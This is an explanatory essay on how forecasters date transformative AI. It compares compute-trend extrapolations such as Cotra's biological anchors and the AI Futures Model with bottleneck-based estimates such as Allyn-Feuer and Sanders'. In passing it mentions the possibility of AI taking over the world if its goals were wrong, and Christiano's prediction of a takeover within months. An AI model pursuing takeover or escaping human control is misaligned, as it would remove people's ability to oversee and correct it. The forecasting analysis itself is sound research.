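# Bottleneck arguments and compute trends in forecasts of transformative AI

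## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, company leaders and economists disagree by decades about when it will arrive. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites two forecasts that are far apart. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still believed more than a century might remain.

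Forecasters who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive look at much the same trends. Each year developers use more computing power and get more out of each unit of it, and their models complete longer and harder tasks. Some forecasters extend these trends and expect AI to be able to do most human work within years. Others argue that automating a whole economy also takes suitable training data, reliability, physical machines and the ability to run long projects, and that it cannot happen until the last of these is in place.

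### Compute, scaling laws and bottlenecks

In this field, "compute" means a quantity of computation. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text or attempts a task, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it does better next time. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses when it runs. Training compute mainly affects how capable a model is, while inference compute affects how much its work costs and how many copies can run at once. A model that uses more inference compute on a single problem also tends to solve harder problems.

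The case for extending the trends starts from scaling laws, which are formulas researchers fit to past training runs. A simple one is *L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the model's prediction error, *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in *C* shrinks the rest of the error by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if *b* were 0.05. Developers can therefore estimate how well a large model will predict before they pay to train it. But the formula doesn't give the value of *L* at which a model could do an accountant's job. Forecasters have to link prediction error to the ability to do such work themselves, and they do so in very different ways.

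Better algorithms let a developer reach the same error with less computation. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. A developer who uses ten times the computation of the reference year, with algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, has thirty times the effective compute.

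Forecasters who expect transformative AI later focus more on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a requirement that limits the result however much the other inputs improve. Four dominate the debate: data, reliability, physical deployment and long-horizon planning. Hardly anyone has recorded how people do most jobs in enough detail for models to learn from. Models also need to be reliable, because one failure in twenty tasks can cost an employer more than the nineteen successes bring in. Physical deployment takes time because people have to build the robots, power stations and factories, and institutions have to permit and adopt them. Long-horizon planning means carrying a project through months of shifting goals and late feedback, and being good at short tasks may not be enough for that.

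### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date of a milestone. People usually quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance reaches 50%, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a distribution held earlier in 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

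Ord's median forecast was 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred. He suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. For example, one person stresses that the world could change within a few years and another that ten to twenty years is more likely, but both are right under Ord's distribution.

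Differences in emphasis explain only part of the disagreement. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each gave a median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Because the milestone was the same, the tenfold gap must come from different beliefs about the technology. By April 2025, Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, which moved his date from roughly 2063 to roughly 2045.

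### One name, several thresholds

Forecasters often use "transformative AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for milestones that are far apart. Automated coding is among the nearest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would choose to keep for coding over its human software engineers. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

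Full automation of remote work is a much higher bar. It requires AI that can do every job task that can be done through a computer, including tasks in law, management, design and accounting, where a program cannot simply check the answer as it can with much code. A stricter threshold also includes price, and requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A system that drafted contracts perfectly at ten times a lawyer's fee would count towards the automation of remote work but would change few law firms. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave the stricter threshold a chance of under 1% by 2043.

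Some forecasters focus on a jump in economic growth rather than on what AI can do. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), gave dates of 2045 or later but expected explosive growth after that, with the economy doubling every year. Most economists don't expect this. Joachim Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reported on a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

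Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate at MIT, is more doubtful still. Inc. Russia reported in October 2026 that he thinks AI could, by the end of the 2020s, automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy. Based on how slowly electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate a quarter of that within ten years, or about 5% of all work, which would raise GDP by about 1.5%. Acemoglu concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but he keeps the forecast because he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. His figure depends mostly on the speed of adoption, so better models alone barely change it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) also distinguishes laboratory progress from its economic effects. He takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly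 put everyone out of work.

A later threshold gives a later date even when forecasters agree about the technology. Suppose AI becomes able to do all remote work in year *T*, and economic growth jumps *D* years later, once AI is cheap and firms have reorganised around it. Since *D* cannot be negative, the chance of reaching the growth milestone by any given year is at most the chance of reaching the remote-work milestone by then. Two people who both believe that *T* is 2035 and *D* is 15 years will report 2035 and 2050 if one is asked about capability and the other about growth.

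### What a large panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates from a much larger group. The institute collected them from April 20 to May 11, 2026, in Wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The project had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when Tetlock and Karger introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also polls superforecasters and the public.

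Wave 8 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, falling short in just one is enough to delay the milestone. The cost criterion is looser than requiring the system to match human cost.

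The median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. These years assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them. The institute first asked how likely that agreement was, and experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 80%. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the chance would pass 50% only around 2057. This is rough, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The condition also adds some delay, because the panel may take time to agree about a system that already exists.

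The same experts gave a much earlier median, 2030, for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028. The experts' medians for the two milestones are therefore about twenty years apart, which shows how much of the public disagreement a change of threshold can produce. The institute also asked about social impact, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which Level 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 means one comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach one of these two levels by 2040, yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This compares an average with a median, but it suggests that a fair number of experts expect transformative effects from AI that falls short of the survey's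 definition of AGI.

The panel's forecasts may be too slow. At the start of the survey wave, the best model could manage software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The 2050 figure should probably be somewhat earlier given this record, but it is hard to tell by how much, because experts who underestimate next year's progress on a software benchmark could still be right that the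 last few occupations will take decades.

### The forecasts side by side

The early end of the range has moved since the survey closed. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their dates for the researcher assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate influenced them most.

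The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change of view was in the right direction, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he complains that people who compare timelines often have different events in mind. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the evidence itself. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show messier work, and AI handling much shorter tasks, than the benchmark trends imply.

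In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast sceptically. The table lists it with the other forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quoted by Redwood Research | March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
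| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | AI able to take over if its goals were wrong, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 |
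| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined in Wave 8 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined in Wave 8 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | Under 1% by 2043 |

Different milestones explain part of this spread. But Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work is also far from Erdil's for remote work, and those milestones are nearly the same. Erdil wrote a year and a half earlier, so new evidence may account for some of the gap. The rest comes from how each side calculates a date. Forecasters who predict early dates mostly estimate when effective compute, boosted by AI's own contribution to research, will cross a certain level. Those who predict late dates estimate when data, reliability,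 physical deployment and long-horizon planning will each be good enough, and take the latest of those years.

The two methods agree if increasing compute is enough to meet the other requirements, for example if models become reliable and learn to plan as they grow. If one requirement improves at its own slower pace, extending the compute trend gives a date that is too early, and the trend alone cannot show by how much.

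## The case from compute trends

Forecasters who use compute trends estimate how much effective compute it would take to train transformative AI, then project how much the largest AI developer will have in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which the developer has enough.

### From a compute requirement to a date

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The forecaster starts by choosing a requirement *R*, the number of FLOP it would take to train the AI with the algorithms of some reference year. Next come three projections. Spending on the largest training run grows by a factor *s* each year, the computation that a dollar buys grows by a factor *p*, and the efficiency of algorithms grows by a factor *a*. Effective compute then grows by *g* = *s* × *p* × *a* each year.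 If today's largest run has effective compute *E*, the number of years until a run meets the requirement is

*T* = log(*R*/*E*) / log(*g*).

Suppose *R* is 100 million times *E*. If developers use four times as much computation each year and their algorithms become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and closes the gap in about 6 years. If the algorithms stop improving, effective compute grows only 4-fold a year and closing the gap takes about 13 years.

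The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, *R*, so it is not very sensitive to changes in *R*. Raising *R* tenfold delays the date by about nine months if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and by about twenty months if it grows 4-fold. A forecaster who assumes 4-fold growth would have to cut *R* by a factor of about 30,000 to get the same date as 24-fold growth with the original *R*. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year. Still, nobody knows *R* even to within a factor of a thousand, and much of the work in these forecasts goes into guessing it.

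### Cotra's biological anchors

Most later forecasts of this kind follow the approach of Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, summarises the six ways she estimated this computation and the weight she gave each.

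| Anchor | What training would take | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, and 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and years of experience per lesson | 10^33 | 10% |
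| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with 1,000 to 1 million seconds per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with 1 million to 1 billion seconds per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to every anchor being far too low. The parameters in the table are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

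The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, the requirement is *R* = *F* × *H* × *D*. *F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. *D* is the number of lessons, which rises with the number of parameters. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to measure whether a change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might need weeks for each lesson (a million seconds is about 12 days, and a billion is about 32 years).

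Cotra considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty, and her technical reviewers disputed this part most. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains why it is hard to settle. A model could practise writing a good next sentence a million times, then write a whole essay one sentence at a time without ever training on whole essays. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, training on short horizons is enough; otherwise, the compute requirement could be 100,000 times higher. Cotra's calculation therefore already included long-horizon planning, as a possible need for more training compute. She assumed that enough compute would produce the ability, whereas forecasters who stress bottlenecks doubt that any amount would.

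The middle of Cotra's distribution lies near 10^35 FLOP. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, with about 10^23 FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, which would close the gap in about 30 years.

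That simple calculation gives 2050. Cotra's full calculation, which assumed that spending would rise rapidly before 2025 and that limits on price and spending would slow growth later, gave a similar date. It put the chance of transformative AI at 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid a false impression of precision. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would then have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is when that cost falls to within the available budget, which might by then be a trillion dollars or more.

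Cotra thought her method would overstate the chances of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could get in the way. She expected it to understate the chances over many decades, since researchers would probably find other ways to build such systems.

### Partial automation and investment

In Cotra's calculation, AI has no effect on its own development until it meets the requirement. Tom Davidson dropped this simplification in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). His milestone was AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Long before that point, AI can do some of these tasks, including some chip and algorithm design. Effective compute then grows faster, which lets AI take over more tasks and speeds up the growth again.

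Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, that increase would take about seven years. In Davidson's model it takes about three, as Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten, and AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Allowing for the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

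Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) applies the same mechanism to the whole economy. AI gradually takes over tasks as effective compute rises, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Adjustment costs slow this process. Building ten years' worth of data centres in one year would make each one far more expensive, so investors spread out the construction.

In GATE, more compute steadily automates the economy, yet its first author, Erdil, still has a late median, about 2045, for full automation of remote work. So both camps find such equations useful. A user of GATE must estimate how much effective compute each further share of tasks requires, though nobody has automated the later shares yet. Someone who thinks most jobs need abilities that today's training barely develops can enter a very large compute requirement, or doubt that any amount of compute describes what is missing.

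### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project now estimate the compute requirement from AI time horizons rather than from the brain. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability. For their AI Futures Model, the group takes METR's measurements for coding tasks and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then estimates how much effective compute should produce that horizon and simulates how quickly developers will get there, accounting for the help they get from AI.

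Forecasts based on measured trends still depend partly on guesswork. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He had also come to think that horizons double every 4 months, not every 5.5. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Reaching a horizon a third as long takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, so the lower requirement alone brought the date forward by about half a year. The faster doubling time applies to every remaining doubling and probably moved the date by more.

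By August, the group was unhappy with the method. It was unclear which time horizon, if any, would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would keep getting faster. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor *u* by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software engineers.

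The calculation from uplift assumes that *u* − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles every *d* months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of 5 months. This gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

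The date depends a good deal on today's uplift, though, which is uncertain. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4 on average. That figure would bring the date forward to about September 2027, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate how much its product helps them. METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and the bottom of that range would delay the date until 2030. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

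Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029, with an interval running to 2050, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval running to 2070. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share a projection of effective compute. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

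These medians were out of date in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the fastest of the group's August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

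The February date deserves less weight than the others. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened is probably flawed, and the futures left after filtering may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model in the same way, and most still give 2027.

### The forecasting record

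The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is that the trends behind them have held up well. Alexander revisited Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He used an assessment by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for longer training runs. Her main error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency instead roughly tripled each year, an increase of about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander puts the rate Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold. (That is higher than the 2.5-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, probably because she expected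 faster growth before then.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow by Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years instead of 30. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030.

Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress because she relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year. Cotra assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a system nobody has built. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks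 than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the calculation. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this at the time as an example of how an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that she had entered growth rates as single numbers, which made the forecast too confident. He was right, as Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

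The requirement itself turned out to matter less. Alexander thinks the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Using that anchor alone barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. He also considers the objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the method, who expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. None had done so by early 2026. AI kept improving mainly because developers used more compute and used it more efficiently, as Cotra had assumed.

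One reader on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The reader pointed out that when she later shortened her timeline, she gave about five reasons, and a higher rate of algorithmic progress was not among them. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind she had, so she could hardly have picked a more convenient one. That rebuts the suspicion about her algorithmic estimate, but it doesn't show that she had little freedom in her other estimates.

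A more basic problem with calling Cotra's date twenty years too late is that AGI has not arrived. Alexander is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts, many of which extend the same trends, and Crox's 2030 date agrees with them partly for that reason. Since 2020, the extrapolators have done well at predicting how fast effective compute would grow and that AI would keep improving as it did. Estimates of how much compute transformative AI requires have been tested much less. Today's models can do most tasks that take a person seconds but have not transformed the economy, which is evidence against the shortest horizons but not much evidence about longer ones.

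Short-range forecasts can be checked against what happened. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
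| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good for a year of very rapid change, especially on FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a current one, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion.

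Respondents who expected full automation by 2030 did no better at forecasting benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Someone can foresee rising scores and still believe that automation is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about how much a benchmark score reveals about progress towards AI that can do everything. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore support the trends but not the early dates people derive from them.

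Extrapolators have also overestimated progress at times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By contrast, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January 14 forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. Todd's October scoring, in which superforecasters and the public had fallen furthest behind, suggests that underestimating progress has been the more common mistake.

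Several prominent forecasters have since shortened their timelines further. In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that progress would soon be very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks such revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. The revisions mostly show people catching up with news that was already public, so they shouldn't count as new evidence for the trend.

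### Whether more compute brings the missing abilities

Effective compute measures an input to AI systems, not the particular abilities employers pay for, such as noticing that a supplier's delivery date makes no sense. Karnofsky raised this worry in 2021, although he found Cotra's forecast the most informative one available. Besides paying for the computation, a developer has to find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which might be prohibitively difficult for scientific research or management.

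The same worry applies to the latest forecasts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, but argues that this is little evidence about other kinds of work. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as one more milestone in AI research. People with long timelines dispute that step because they think developers would still have to collect data from all the other fields.

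Members of the AI Futures Project share some of these doubts. Their model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably lengthen his timeline a bit. Halstead worries that poor judgement or poor alignment could hold back an AI with good enough technical skills. The AI Futures Project also calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

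Extrapolators reply that critics keep naming obstacles that more compute then overcomes. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes a recent case. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast argued that AI needed to be a hundred times more reliable before it could do significant jobs, or needed to learn continually as people do. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Karpathy had reversed his view.

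As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had solved continual learning or any of the other supposed blockers before AI models became useful for long tasks. Developers had used more data and compute, and the models had become less likely to fail at each step, until they completed long chains of steps often enough to make delegation worthwhile. Earlier predictions that progress would stall had failed in the same way. Karnofsky adds that if one weakness holds up progress, money and talent will go towards fixing it, and that a few decades is a long time to look for a fix.

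This record should make anyone hesitate before declaring an ability out of reach. But coding was the most favourable case. Computers can check whether code works, so developers could use verifiable rewards to give models enormous numbers of attempts, and AI companies had made coding agents their top priority. The late 2025 advance came from combining more compute with a supply of checkable tasks, which Karnofsky feared would be missing in other fields. Wiblin himself counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

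In the extrapolators' formula, a difficult ability makes *R* larger. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, an ability that takes a hundred times more of it to learn delays the date by about a year and a half. But if developers have no way to let a model practise the work, a larger *R* doesn't describe the problem, because no amount of compute would be enough. The date would then depend on how quickly they could create a way to practise it.

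## The case from many requirements that must all be met

A forecaster who doubts that compute will bring every missing ability can list everything transformative AI requires and estimate the chance of getting each item in time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most explicit forecast of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They named ten requirements, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

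Both worked in AI. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on possible successors to the transistor, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They wrote the forecast for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance at between about 10% and 45%.

### The ten requirements

The contest asked about AI that is quick and cheap to train and can then do almost any task of economic or strategic value for about what a person would charge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour, including the cost of running the AI, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. This is a generous limit, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less. They also required large-scale deployment by 2043, and replacing every driver with self-driving cars would not be enough.

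| Requirement | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
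| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Each probability is conditional on meeting every requirement above it. The 60% for algorithms reflects slow progress on problems that had looked much easier than AGI, such as driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. The second requirement is there because much skilled work can be learned only through slow feedback from the real world, so an AI that learned at a human pace might miss the deadline.

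Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of supplying enough chips and electricity by averaging over seven equally likely levels of need. At the lowest level, AI requires fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips), and they gave a 98% chance of supplying both the chips and the power. At the highest, it requires more than a billion wafers, and the chance falls below 1%. The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past the deadline. "Delay caused by AI itself" covers the possibility that an expensive superintelligence advises people to slow down.

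The 2100 column shows that multiplying many probabilities doesn't have to produce a tiny number. Most of the pessimism comes from the deadline. Sanders later guessed, without much thought, that the chance might be 3% by 2053.

### Why running costs get only 16%

The lowest figure in the table is based on an estimate of the human brain's computation. Cotra had estimated that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each fires roughly once a second. At one FLOP per firing, that makes 10^15 FLOP per second, and in several calculations she allowed ten times as much.

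Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Cotra's range was far too low. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed about 1,000 units of an artificial neural network to reproduce the signals of a single neuron from the cortex. A neuron also has about 100 chances to fire each second, and it has to compute whether to fire at each one, even if it stays silent. Multiplying Cotra's range by 1,000 and by 100 gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

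Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, delivered about 10^15 useful FLOP per second and might have rented for $2.50 an hour in bulk. Matching the brain would therefore have taken between 100,000 and a million chips, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour. They required a factor of at least 100,000, because the $25 also has to cover training and robots.

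They didn't expect hardware to provide most of this. The computation a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year, or roughly 38-fold over 15 years, and they reserved the last five years before 2043 for manufacturing. Electricity use is even harder to reduce. A million H100s would use about $100,000 of electricity every hour, and the physics of transistors limits how far that can fall. They were almost certain that if AI did cost no more than a human by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain.

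Nobody knew how much less, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels of need, from 10^16 FLOP per second or below to 10^25 or above. For AI that needs *F* FLOP per second, on chips that give *h* times as much computation per dollar as the H100, the hourly cost in dollars is

*F* / (4 × 10^14 × *h*).

They gave a 50% chance that *h* would be about 10 and a 40% chance that it would be about 100, with the remaining 10% on better and worse outcomes. The combinations that cost less than $25 have a total probability of 15.6%, which rounds to 16%.

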